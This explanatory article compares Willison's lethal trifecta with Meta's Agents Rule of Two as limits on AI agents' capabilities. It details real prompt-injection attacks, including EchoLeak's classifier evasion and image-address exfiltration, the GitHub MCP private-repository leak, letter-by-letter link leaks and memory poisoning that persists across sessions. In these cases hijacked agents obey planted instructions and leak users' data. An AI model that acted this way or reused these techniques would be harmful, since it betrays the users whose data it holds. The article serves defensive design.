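# The lethal trifecta and Meta's Agents Rule of Two: limits on what an AI agent may combine

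## The attack and the two rules

The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two are design rules for AI agents, which are language models that can operate software on a person's behalf. An agent may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or a web page, and nobody has found a dependable way to prevent this. Both rules therefore restrict which capabilities an agent may combine, rather than changing the model. Simon Willison, an independent developer and researcher, described the trifecta on 16 June 2025 as a warning about data theft. Meta published the Rule of Two on 31 October 2025. It builds on Willison's idea and a security policy of the Chromium browser project, and it also covers damage other than theft.

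### Agents, tools and sessions

An agent consists of a language model and a set of tools. A tool is ordinary software that the model can trigger by writing a request in a fixed format, such as a request to search the inbox, fetch a page, or run a command. A program around the model carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another request.

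This accumulated text goes into the context window, which is the text the model can take in at one time. The window holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the tools' results, and the model's own earlier output. A session is one run of an agent with one context window, and a new session starts with an empty window. If a long task overflows the window, many agents use compaction, which Willison (2026) describes as summarizing everything so far so that the work can continue.

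*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists three differences between an agent and a chatbot. An agent has delegated authority, so a harmful output may become a bank transaction or a database update, whereas a chatbot would only display it. An agent also keeps memories and unfinished plans from one step to the next. Finally, it reads material from sources its user does not control, and some of that material may contain instructions meant for the agent.

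Security researchers usually simplify the situation further. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) treats the whole agent as a function, y = F(q, C), where q is the user's query, C is everything that comes in from outside, and y is the resulting tool calls. It treats the user as trusted and the suppliers of C as untrusted. It describes the agent as "honest but vulnerable", meaning that the agent does not intend to harm its user but may treat an instruction in C as though it had arrived in q. Both design rules assume the same, so they do not cover a model that does damage without an attacker.

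### Why the model cannot reliably tell who is speaking

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's web page all end up in one list of numbers, which the model then continues.

Putting markers around untrusted text and telling the model to treat that text only as material to work on can fail to stop an attack. An online course produced with OpenAI taught this defence in 2023. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, reports getting past it without touching the markers. He supplied a sentence about owls, then a line that looked like the finished summary of that sentence, then a request for a poem about a panda. The model wrote the poem. The fake summary had made the first job look done, so a new instruction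 could plausibly come next.

Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison misleads people. Parameterized queries work because a database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter uses a system that scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it. The line may work. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term "confused deputy",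 which means a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. He doubts that the model's weakness will ever be repaired, as it can be in ordinary confused deputies.

Developers use special tags to divide a model's input into roles: the system's instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools. Training is supposed to teach models to treat tool output as information and never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models represent these roles internally as the tags define them. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the different tags and trained simple classifiers, which they call role probes, to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the text was identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They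 then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the probes rated the reasoning passages 85% likely to be the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83% with all tags removed, and 85% again when the entire conversation, including the reasoning, was wrapped in user tags.

The model judged a passage's role almost entirely by its style, and the tag had little effect. These numbers come from one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. This explains why training against known attacks has tended to leave models vulnerable to new wordings, though it doesn't prove that a model could never learn to respect its tags. Ye and colleagues expect new attacks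 to keep appearing as old ones are blocked, until models really do perceive roles.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, after SQL injection, and has since complained that people use the term to mean jailbreaking. In a March 2024 post, he distinguishes the two. Jailbreaking is an attempt, typically by the user, to get past the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection is an attack on an application built with a model, and he insists that the term applies only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text.

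A filter trained on jailbreaks will look for requests that are objectionable in themselves, such as one for a napalm recipe. It can miss an injected instruction to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a certain address, because the user might well have asked for exactly that. The instruction is an attack only because of who wrote it, and the model has trouble establishing who did.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection can overlap. Many applications add safety rules through the developer's instructions, and a user who overrides those rules is arguably doing both. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as prompt injection whenever the user's text imitates a more privileged role. The two design rules concern only prompt injection in which a third party writes something and the agent reads it while working, without the user seeing it happen.

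### The lethal trifecta

The warning in Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, concerns three capabilities which are harmless enough separately:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images under an attacker's control can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

An attacker can write to an agent that has all three, have it look up something private, and have it send the result back. The third ingredient, a way to send data out, includes loading an image from a website as well as sending mail, because the image's address can contain stolen text and the attacker's server records every address requested from it. Even a link that the user might click is enough. A single tool can also supply more than one ingredient. A tool that reads email brings in both private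 data and untrusted content, since anyone can send the user a message.

Willison's post lists 17 reported cases from April 2023 onwards, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. The vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. He worried most about users whom no vendor can protect this way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, encourages users to combine tools from different makers in one agent. Tools that are safe on their own may be dangerous together, and no maker is in a position to see the whole combination. Willison knew of design techniques for developers but none that would help these users, so he advised them to "avoid that lethal trifecta combination entirely".

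Willison was skeptical of products that promise to detect attacks. Vendors of these "guardrails" advertise that they catch 95% of attempts, which he considers a failing grade in web security because attackers can keep rephrasing until something gets through. Willison (2025) gave parameterized queries as a counterexample to the common claim that no security measure is perfect. They stop SQL injection every time when applied correctly, and programmers can find and fix mistakes in applying them. Avoiding the trifecta offers that kind of certainty about data theft without waiting for a model that resists every attack. An agent that has no way to send anything out can't leak data, however the attack is worded.

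### Meta's version

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) opens with a time limit. The rule applies "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Until then, an agent may have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- **[A]** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **[B]** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **[C]** it can change state or communicate externally.

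An exception applies when a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot start a new session with a fresh context window. The agent must not then operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta hoped that a second model monitoring the first might one day provide such validation, but for now it preferred human approval and conventional software controls.

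The definitions of [A], [B] and [C] leave much room for interpretation. In the accompanying diagram, Meta describes [A] as data from external authors, which may contain an injection. [B] includes users' private data, company secrets, source code and the settings of production systems. [C] covers any action that changes something, as well as sending data out through web requests or tool calls.

[A] is the hardest property to define. In the Hacker News discussion of the rule, one participant asked whether a company's customer database counts as trustworthy. Willison answered that anything an attacker might be able to fill in is untrusted, including a database that takes entries from a public form. The participant replied that this would make any customer database that has ever stored an email untrusted, perhaps including the records a business relies on most. In mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two*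 (2025), a set of notes on Meta's post, Michael Bargury pointed out that an inbox holds untrusted messages alongside private ones, so something has to sort them. He also wondered whether "change state" includes the agent's own notes to itself. Meta's text does not settle this, but the term should include them if the agent keeps a permanent scratch pad, since an injection that reaches the pad can return in a later session.

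An agent can give up a property without giving up a tool. One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web [A] and knows the user's private details [B]. It can still make bookings, but Meta classes it as [AB] because a person confirms every reservation or payment, and the assistant may only open web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has composed itself. An attacker should not be able to exploit the limited form of [C] that remains. Bargury liked this and saw it as different from Willison's approach of removing a whole leg of the trifecta. Whether an agent complies with the rule therefore also depends on how well its restrictions are built, which can't be judged from a list of its tools.

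Meta counts properties per session because an injection stays in the context window once it is there. The security researchers Schneier and Raghavan, whom Willison (2025) quoted in October, point out that clearing the window loses the agent's context, keeping it leaves the injection in place, and summarizing it carries the injection into the summary. A compacted window is derived from the same untrusted text, so it is hard to see how it could count as the fresh one that Meta has in mind.

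Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. It may begin as [AC], browsing the internet with no access to private data, and then switch permanently to internal systems with its communication disabled. The pages it read are still in its context window, so it keeps [A] while gaining [B], and must lose all of [C]. Meta mentions disabling only communication, but by its own definition an agent that could still write to those internal systems would have all three properties.

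### How the two rules differ

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted side | Content an attacker could control | The same, as [A] |
| What needs protecting | Private data | Private data and sensitive systems, as [B] |
| What the agent can do | Communicate externally | Communicate externally or change state, as [C] |
| Harm in view | Theft of data | Theft of data and other severe damage |
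| Unit | The agent and its combined tools | One session |
| Exception | None for users who combine tools | All three under supervision |
| Expiry | None stated | When injection can be reliably detected and refused |

The changes to [B] and [C], in the middle of the table, together extend the rule to attacks that do damage without leaking data. Suppose an agent reads bug reports from the public and can restart or reconfigure a company's servers, but can't send anything out. The trifecta doesn't cover this agent because it can't leak data, yet an attacker who files the right bug report could still take the servers down. Under Meta's rule the agent has [A], [B] and [C], so it may not run unsupervised. Willison immediately welcomed the addition. He wrote that his own model covered only exfiltration and left out nastier risks.

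Every agent that has the trifecta also has Meta's three properties, so the Rule of Two is stricter about which agents it covers. But it can be more lenient about what it permits, because it allows an agent to have all three properties if a human approves each action. Willison's advice to people who mix their own tools includes no such exception.

Meta's rule allows seven of the eight possible combinations of the three properties, counting the case where an agent has none, and forbids only the combination of all three. It treats the seven allowed combinations alike, and it doesn't distinguish degrees of the same property. For example, read access to one calendar and read access to a hospital's patient records both count as [B].

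Meta sets no numerical threshold for "reliably" in the expiry clause and names nobody to decide when it has been met. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against three of its models in its coding agent, and Willison replied that he would like more independent confirmation. Even solving injection might not be enough. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes confusion about who gave an instruction from a second route to harm, in which private data read by one tool passes into a call to another and crosses a boundary. This can happen even when every call matches what the user wanted.

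### From "safe" to "lower risk"

Meta illustrated its rule with three overlapping circles under the title "Choose Two". It labelled the centre, where all three overlap, "Danger". In the first version it also labelled each overlap of two circles "Safe", and Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a copy dated 4 November, still describes the diagram that way.

Willison praised the rule in a post of 2 November but later objected to one of the three labels, the one for agents that combine [A] and [C]. Such an agent reads untrusted text and can act on the world, so it "can still produce harmful results" even without access to private data or private systems. He saw no neat fix, because an exception for that pair would make the rule less simple, and its simplicity was what made it attractive.

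Mick Ayzenberg, a Meta security researcher who co-wrote the rule, replied on Hacker News, and Willison added the reply to his post. Ayzenberg said that [B] covers any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without [B] may write and communicate freely, but not with any system that matters for its user's security. He had in mind an agent in a tight sandbox or one cut off from production. Meta also changed the three labels from "safe" to "lower risk". In another Hacker News comment, Ayzenberg called the criticism of the old label "100% valid" and said that the rule describes a minimum bar and was never meant to be sufficient for security. Another participant had worried that people would treat it as sufficient, having seen how a single sentence that managers like to hear can derail a whole approach to security.

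The clarification answers Willison's objection largely by definition. If an [AC] agent could do serious harm by writing somewhere, then that place was a sensitive system and the agent was [ABC] all along. This is consistent, but it makes the rule harder to use. A developer can list an agent's tools in a few minutes, but deciding which of the systems behind them are sensitive takes judgement, and people who want to ship a product will be tempted to count too few. The definition also refers to harm to the agent's own user. A hijacked [AC] agent that sends spam to strangers might not affect its user's security, and Meta lists the spread of spam among the problems that the rule does not address.

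### What "deterministically reduced" means

Meta promises that for those who follow the framework, the severity of security risks is "deterministically reduced". This refers to how bad the outcome of an attack can be, not how often attacks succeed. An [AB] agent is as easy to hijack as an [ABC] agent with the same model, but the attacker gains less from hijacking it.

"Deterministically" means that the limit sits in the program around the model. A model's response to an attack varies from one attempt to the next, and so does the response of a filter that is itself a model. If the program has no tool for sending mail, no sequence of tokens can make it send mail. David C estimates the damage by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. By that measure, removing a tool changes the worst case, but adding a filter that stops 95% of attacks does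 not. Willison made the same point in June 2026 about Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests. OpenAI states that injections can still appear in what ChatGPT reads and distort its answers, but Willison liked that the restriction on outgoing requests does not depend on a model's judgement.

A deterministic limit can work as designed every time and still let private data out. Anthropic's Claude had a tool for fetching web pages that, much like Meta's travel assistant, refused addresses the model had put together itself, but it accepted links found on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, as Willison recounts, Ayush Paul showed that a website could offer a link for each letter of the alphabet and have the model spell out private information by choosing which links to follow. He extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped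 the tool from following such links.

The exception for supervised agents carries no such guarantee, because a person who approves actions can be careless or tired. Meta concedes this in its section on limitations, giving the example of a compliant design that fails because a user blindly confirms a warning. Meta also says there that the rule does not cover the milder results of injection, such as false information in the agent's answer, or dangers that need no injection, including hallucinations, ordinary mistakes by the agent and excessive privileges. It therefore calls the rule a supplement to older principles such as least privilege, which gives every program only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that reads nothing from outsiders and holds every production password in the company is a [BC] agent and satisfies the Rule of Two, but one mistaken command from it could still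 delete the customer database.

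## An email assistant under each configuration

Meta explains its rule with an imaginary agent, Email-Bot, which summarizes new mail, looks through older mail for context and sends replies. Meta describes an attack in which a spam message contains instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. When the user asks for a summary, the program around the model fetches the new messages, and the spam enters the context window with the rest. If the model follows the instructions, it uses its tools to search the inbox and send the results. The attack needs [A] to get the instructions to the model, [B] to read the private mail and [C] to send it out. Meta also mentions a second attack, in which the hijacked bot sends phishing messages to the user's friends.

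PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a security company's report from January 2026, describes how its researchers extracted the contents of dozens of messages from Superhuman's email assistant. The user had only asked for a summary of recent mail and had not opened the attacker's email in the inbox. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw.

Meta offers three repairs for Email-Bot, and each takes away one property:

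- **[BC]**: the bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the context window.
- **[AC]**: the bot has no access to sensitive data or systems. Meta suggests a test environment for training, where an injection may arrive but finds nothing of value.
- **[AB]**: the bot reads everything, but it sends new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

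Some invented numbers make the drawbacks easier to see. Suppose that 40 messages arrive in one day, 10 of them from people the user knows. Of the other 30, six matter to the user, including a first enquiry from a customer and an appointment notice from a clinic. Another 23 are newsletters and advertisements, and one is the spam message. Twelve messages need a reply, eight from people the user knows and four from strangers.

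| Configuration | Messages the bot reads | Replies it sends unaided | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three properties | 40 | 12 | Nothing, but the spam can empty the inbox |
| [BC] | 10 | 8 | Search 30 messages for the six that matter and write four replies |
| [AC] | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| [AB], free sending to known people | 40 | 8 | Check four drafts |
| [AB], approval for every message | 40 | 0 | Check 12 drafts |

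[BC] can't go through mail from strangers, which is the job many people would want an assistant to do. The [AC] version is useful to the bot's developers but isn't an email assistant for anyone. A company could perhaps use the [AC] version on a public enquiries address that receives nothing confidential. This version would need a separate account for sending, since an account that the user's friends trust is arguably a sensitive system in itself. [AB] inconveniences the user least, with four interruptions a day.

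### What still gets through

Under [BC], the filter checks who sent a message, so an attacker only needs to get text into a message from a trusted sender. The attacker may take over a friend's account, or a colleague may forward a stranger's message and ask the user to deal with it. The stranger's text then arrives under the name of the colleague, who may not know it is there. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Håkon Måløy on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. Hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot copy them into the new document, and from there into the next one. A trusted colleague could unknowingly attach such a document, and a list of trusted senders wouldn't stop it.

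The model may not obey a malicious message that gets past the filter. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested agents with malicious email from senders they trusted, and the agents immediately flagged blunt requests for passwords and keys, whoever had sent them. One attack succeeded after the testers planted a fraudulent bank routing number in five places: two sets of meeting notes, an audit trail, a list of payees and a casual reminder from a trusted sender. The agent checked the change against its other sources, and they agreed. A friend's hijacked account may therefore not be enough by itself. But four of the five plants were outside the mail, which a filter on senders doesn't cover.

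The recipient list under [AB] stops the bot from mailing the inbox to an attacker. It does much less against Meta's second attack, because the friends the attacker wants to deceive are on the list. A hijacked bot could tell all of them that the user has a new bank account. Requiring approval for every message would give the user a chance to catch this, if the user reads the drafts. In a test Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers supervised a coding agent and were asked partway through to approve a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6% refused. Anthropic was making the case for its own automatic checks, and approving commands differs from reading emails, but the result is evidence against relying on supervision by people who click through many requests.

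### Spam and private mail in the same inbox

In its fixes, Meta assumes a designer can remove [A] and [B] separately. As Bargury objected, an inbox mixes untrusted input [A] with private data [B], so a bot that can read mail has both properties unless something sorts the messages first.

The sorting has to happen outside the model that holds the privileges, because a model that reads a message to decide whether to trust it has already been exposed to its contents. Ordinary software can sort by the sender's address, which is how [BC] would work. This answers the objection only for mail from known senders, because many of the remaining messages are both untrusted and private. For example, the clinic's appointment notice comes from an address the user has never seen, and it may contain medical information. The bot regains [A] if the filter lets the notice in, but the user loses one of the six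 messages that mattered if the filter holds it back.

[AC] avoids the difficulty by giving up the inbox, which is hardly a solution. [AB] works better because it doesn't require sorting incoming mail. It treats all 40 messages as possibly hostile and checks what goes out, when the program has the exact address it is about to use. For a bot that has to read a real inbox, [AB] is the only one of the three fixes that meets Bargury's objection, but its protection then depends entirely on the limits on [C].

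### Changing configuration within a session

Email-Bot could recover some of what it loses by switching between pairs of properties. Suppose it begins the day as [BC], reads the 10 messages from known senders and answers eight of them. The program then disables sending for the rest of the session and opens the other 30 messages. The bot is now [AB]. It can tell the user which six matter, but it can't email anything out after reading the spam.

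The same steps would be unsafe in the opposite order. If the bot read the strangers' messages first and then moved on to messages from the user's friends with sending enabled, the spam's instructions would still be in the context window, even with the inbox disconnected. Once untrusted or private text is in the window, the program cannot remove [A] or [B] from the session, but it can remove [C] at any time by disabling the tools. It must do so before the window contains both private and untrusted text.

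Meta's one-way switch from [AC] to internal systems follows the same logic, and restoring communication later in the session would give the agent all three properties. Meta tells designers to keep an attack from completing the chain from [A] through [B] to [C], but private data is also at risk if the agent read it before the attack arrived. An injection can instruct the agent to reveal anything already in its context window, so an agent that started with internal systems and then opened the web would expose whatever it had read.

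Disabling communication also requires restricting what the assistant can display. In the Superhuman attack, the assistant leaked the text through the address of an image in its answer to the user, without sending any mail. An Email-Bot with its sending tool disabled could leak the inbox the same way through its summary of the 30 messages.

### What a fresh session carries with it

After reading mail from strangers, the bot can't answer the new customer in the same session without approval. Meta's rule allows a new session with a fresh context window, which could have [B] and [C]. That window contains neither the spam nor the customer's question. The easiest way to pass the question along is in a summary written by the model that read the spam, but the spam could influence that summary.

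Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) demonstrates the danger with a travel assistant. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the assistant with Amazon's Bedrock Agents service. When the service's memory feature is on, a model summarizes each session at its end, and the service inserts the summary into the agent's instructions in later sessions. The researchers had a user give the assistant a link to a page about national parks. Hidden text on the page imitated the tags that mark where a conversation begins and ends, so the summarizing model treated the attacker's words as part of its own instructions and wrote them into the summary. The assistant behaved normally that day, but in a later session it silently sent the user's conversation to the attacker's server. The researchers had left Amazon's optional filter off, and Amazon replied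 that turning it on provides effective protection.

Like summaries, files and databases can carry an attack from one session to another. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted text in one session, then made an innocent request in a new session that kept only what the agent had stored. Across 486 test cases and five models, the planted text took effect in about 42% of cases, and in 40% of those set in a travel business. False facts succeeded 74% of the time, attempts to redirect the agent's actions 36%, and attempts to change its preferences 7%. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note contains an instruction to name a different company as the recipient in expense summaries. The agent stores this as a default rule and still follows it in a later session, after the note is gone.

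Better summarizers help with planted instructions but much less with planted facts. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that decide which tool calls to allow based on the user's request. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and a transaction record tells the agent to pay the attacker. The program blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. When the context window fills up, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. The program mistakes the summary for the user's words and allows the payment.

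The strongest summarizing models that Fei and colleagues tested usually flagged such instructions but rarely flagged an account number that an attacker had written as plain data. When a user had stated whom to pay for rent and a forged notice gave a different account, rules derived from the user's own words never allowed payment to the forged account. Rules derived from the summary allowed it in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another.

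Fei and colleagues also prove a limit for any system that sees only text and has no record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts an account number from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. Then p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how distinguishable the two kinds of text are. It ranges from 0, when they are statistically identical, to 1, when they never overlap. An attacker who imitates a real invoice closely enough reduces the distance to 0, and the system must then accept both kinds of record equally often. They propose copying the user's messages across word for word, with a cryptographic tag that reveals tampering, and deriving the permissions from those messages alone. No attack succeeded in 40 runs with this in place. It protects a payee the user has named, but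 if the user only says "pay the invoice", the limit applies again.

A summary can contain false approvals even when no attacker is involved. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found them in 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries that two small open models wrote for their successors. Some listed an approval as valid after the person had withdrawn it. In 120 runs that started from such summaries, the successor took an unauthorized action 24 times. This fell to seven when Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler. An Email-Bot that needs approval to send should therefore keep its record of approvals in ordinary software.

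The safest way to carry information into the next session is to carry very little. In a design from *L3M* (2026), a separate model with no files and no network access reads the untrusted page and answers one question about it. A program turns the reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear", and only that word reaches the agent that can act. A hijacked reader model can still give the wrong word, but it can't pass on an instruction. Email-Bot could use this design to check whether each stranger's message needs a reply. The next session would receive a "yes" for the customer's message, but not the day the customer proposed for a meeting. *Twin Agent* (2026) lets the reader model pass "bounded hints" to the privileged agent. These hints carry more of the meaning, but they also give an attacker more room to influence that agent.

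### The travel assistant, and whether narrowing is enough

Meta's travel assistant has most of these problems at once. Meta classifies it as [AB], even though it can still make bookings and fetch pages, because confirmations and a limit on web addresses narrow [C]. Whether these restrictions amount to removing [C] depends on what a hijacked model can still do under them.

Any choice can carry information if an attacker can observe it. In Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, the model spelled out private details by following one link per letter. A choice among 26 links conveys log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so a few dozen choices are enough for a name and an employer. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic has since closed that route, and the tool now opens only the exact addresses that the user typed or the companion search tool returned. That is very close to Meta's design. The remaining channel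 is much smaller, but an attacker with two pages among the search results could in principle still learn the answer to a yes-or-no question from which one the model opens. When Anthropic launched the tool, it warned developers about the remaining risk and recommended the tool only for trusted environments or data that isn't sensitive (Willison, 2025).

An attacker can also receive data through the services of a company on the list of trusted domains. Superhuman allowed images from Google's documents domain, where anyone can create a form and read what is submitted to it. In another case, which Willison described in January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's servers, and an attacker supplied a key to his own account there so that the agent would upload the user's files to that account.

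Even a message to the agent's own user can leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork asks for approval before it sends messages to anyone except its user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an injection that made the agent send its user a Teams message with images from the attacker's site. The image addresses contained links from which anyone could download the user's files, and opening the message sent those links to the attacker. The attack worked in all five trials.

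Approval also fails when displaying a draft is enough to leak it. PromptArmor found that in Notion, a workspace application, data leaked whether or not the user accepted the AI's edit, because the browser loaded an image in the edit before the user decided. Notion Mail's drafting assistant could also display such images in email drafts. Users can also review only what the application shows them. In Copilot Cowork, the contents of the malicious message stayed hidden even when the user clicked on the action that sent it.

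Narrowing [C] can replace removing it if no choice left to the model can deliver private data to an outsider or do serious damage. Email-Bot comes fairly close to preventing data theft if it sends only plain text to a fixed list of people and its own screen loads no outside images, though the user's friends would remain exposed to phishing. The travel assistant is further from meeting the condition because it keeps fetching web pages after learning the user's details. It could do the research first and lose web access before it receives those details. Bookings would still have to leave the system, so the confirmation screen would need to show every field sent to the hotel, including the special requests box, where a hijacked model could put a passport number.

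## Two data thefts: Microsoft 365 Copilot and the GitHub tool server

Security researchers published two demonstrations of data theft in the weeks before Willison described the trifecta, and he cited both. On 26 May 2025, the Zurich security company Invariant Labs showed how to extract private information from a GitHub account through GitHub's MCP server. On 11 June, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, disclosed EchoLeak, an attack that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an organization's internal data after an outsider sent a single email. Each attack needed all three of Meta's properties. Microsoft could repair Copilot on its own servers, but the GitHub attack worked through access that users themselves had granted.

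### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. It first searches the user's mailbox, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the context window. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee and so put text in a mailbox that Copilot searches.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the email carrying the untrusted text [A] reached Copilot. The email had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognize injections. The researchers worded their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let them through. Copilot also had to retrieve the email from the whole mailbox. Systems of this kind usually split documents into pieces and retrieve those closest in meaning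 to the question, so the researchers wrote a long email in sections, each claiming to cover a different everyday topic, such as leave of absence. They repeated the instructions in every section, so an ordinary question about any of these topics could bring them into the context window.

The private data [B] was everything else in the context window, which could include the conversation so far and anything Copilot had retrieved from the organization's files and messages. The email contained an instruction to choose the most sensitive item. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" because the attacker used text from outside the organization to reach data inside it. Willison (2025) doubted that this needed a new term because he saw it as the usual weakness behind prompt injection.

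Copilot couldn't send email, so the data left through its answer [C]. As in the Superhuman attack, the model put the stolen text into an image address, which the user's browser requested when it displayed the answer. Microsoft had two defences against this. Copilot deleted external links and images from its answers, but the filter missed those written in a less common notation. The browser could also load images only from listed domains. The attacker's server wasn't listed, but Microsoft Teams was, and a Teams preview service would fetch any address included in a request. The browser therefore contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's own server. The email also told Copilot not to cite it as a source, so the user would have seen at most a broken image.

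This was a demonstration, and there is no evidence that anyone used the flaw against a real victim. According to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, a month before the disclosure. Customers didn't have to install anything. Ravia says they couldn't have protected themselves earlier because no administrator setting would have stopped the attack, and Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Microsoft rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10, or critical, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public vulnerability record. The US standards agency NIST rates it 7.5, or high. NIST's score is lower because the agency did not count the attack as crossing from one security domain into another and saw no effect on the integrity of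 data.

Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first "zero-click" attack on a major AI application, meaning that the user need not click on anything or point the assistant at a malicious document. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product that followed the same pattern. In February 2024, Rehberger found that a phishing email could make Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link, though the user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, about six months before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak.

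### The attack on GitHub's server

GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories. On a typical public repository, anyone can file issues, such as bug reports, and read pull requests, which are proposed changes to the project's files. GitHub's MCP server gives an agent tools to read repositories and issues and to open pull requests. The user connects the agent with an access token that determines which repositories the agent can reach.

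Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test with a demonstration account that owned several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. The researchers filed an issue on the game [A]. They worded it as a suggestion for giving the project's author more recognition, and used it to request information about the author and their other work. A user then asked Claude 4 Opus, in Anthropic's desktop application, to look at the open issues. The model read the issue, opened the private repositories [B] and wrote what it found into a pull request on the public one [C]. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and their salary.

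Every tool worked as GitHub had designed it, so the attacker didn't need to find a gap in a filter. Willison had worried that users would put the trifecta together from several MCP servers. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, he observed that GitHub's server supplied all three ingredients "in a single package" and admitted that he didn't know the best fix.

The researchers owned the account, so this too was a demonstration rather than a real theft. Invariant Labs considered every agent that used the server vulnerable, whichever model it ran on. The company called the flaw critical, but it also sells a product for detecting such attacks. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, an independent news report, likewise described the attack as easy to carry out and potentially very harmful.

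By default, Anthropic's application asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the theft at the pull request. Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

### What GitHub could repair

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by changing its server alone, because the server's code had no bug. Invariant recommended applying least privilege by giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also offered a rule for its own product that limits an agent to one repository per session. If the agent has started working in the Pacman game's repository, the product blocks any call that names a different one.

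GitHub nevertheless added several protections. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents send to public repositories and blocking anything that looks like a password or access key. In December, GitHub (2025) introduced "lockdown mode", which hides from agents any text in public repositories written by people without push access (the right to change the project's files directly). GitHub also started removing invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests. The same announcement mentions a read-only mode and an option to enable tools individually, so users can leave out those that write.

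The table compares these measures against the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated.

| Measure | Property it limits | Active without the user's choice | Effect on the Pacman attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking passwords and keys | [C] | Yes | None, since a salary is neither |
| Removing hidden text | [A] | Yes | None, since the instructions were in plain view |
| Lockdown mode | [A] | No | The agent can't read the stranger's issue |
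| Read-only mode | [C] | No | The agent can't open a pull request |
| Token for the public repository only | [B] | No | The agent finds nothing private |
| One repository per session | [B], when the session starts in the public repository | No | The agent can't open the private repositories |

Only the four measures that depend on the user would have prevented this theft, not the two that protect everyone. When GitHub introduced the scanning, it acknowledged that this wouldn't stop leaks of data other than secrets, and it advised users to limit their tokens.

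GitHub has an understandable reason for leaving lockdown mode off. A public project collects issues largely to hear from strangers, and an agent in lockdown mode can't read their bug reports. In 2025, when the filter was only a proposal, DevClass called it crude for this reason, because it would exclude many useful contributions. An Email-Bot that reads mail only from friends would similarly miss useful messages.

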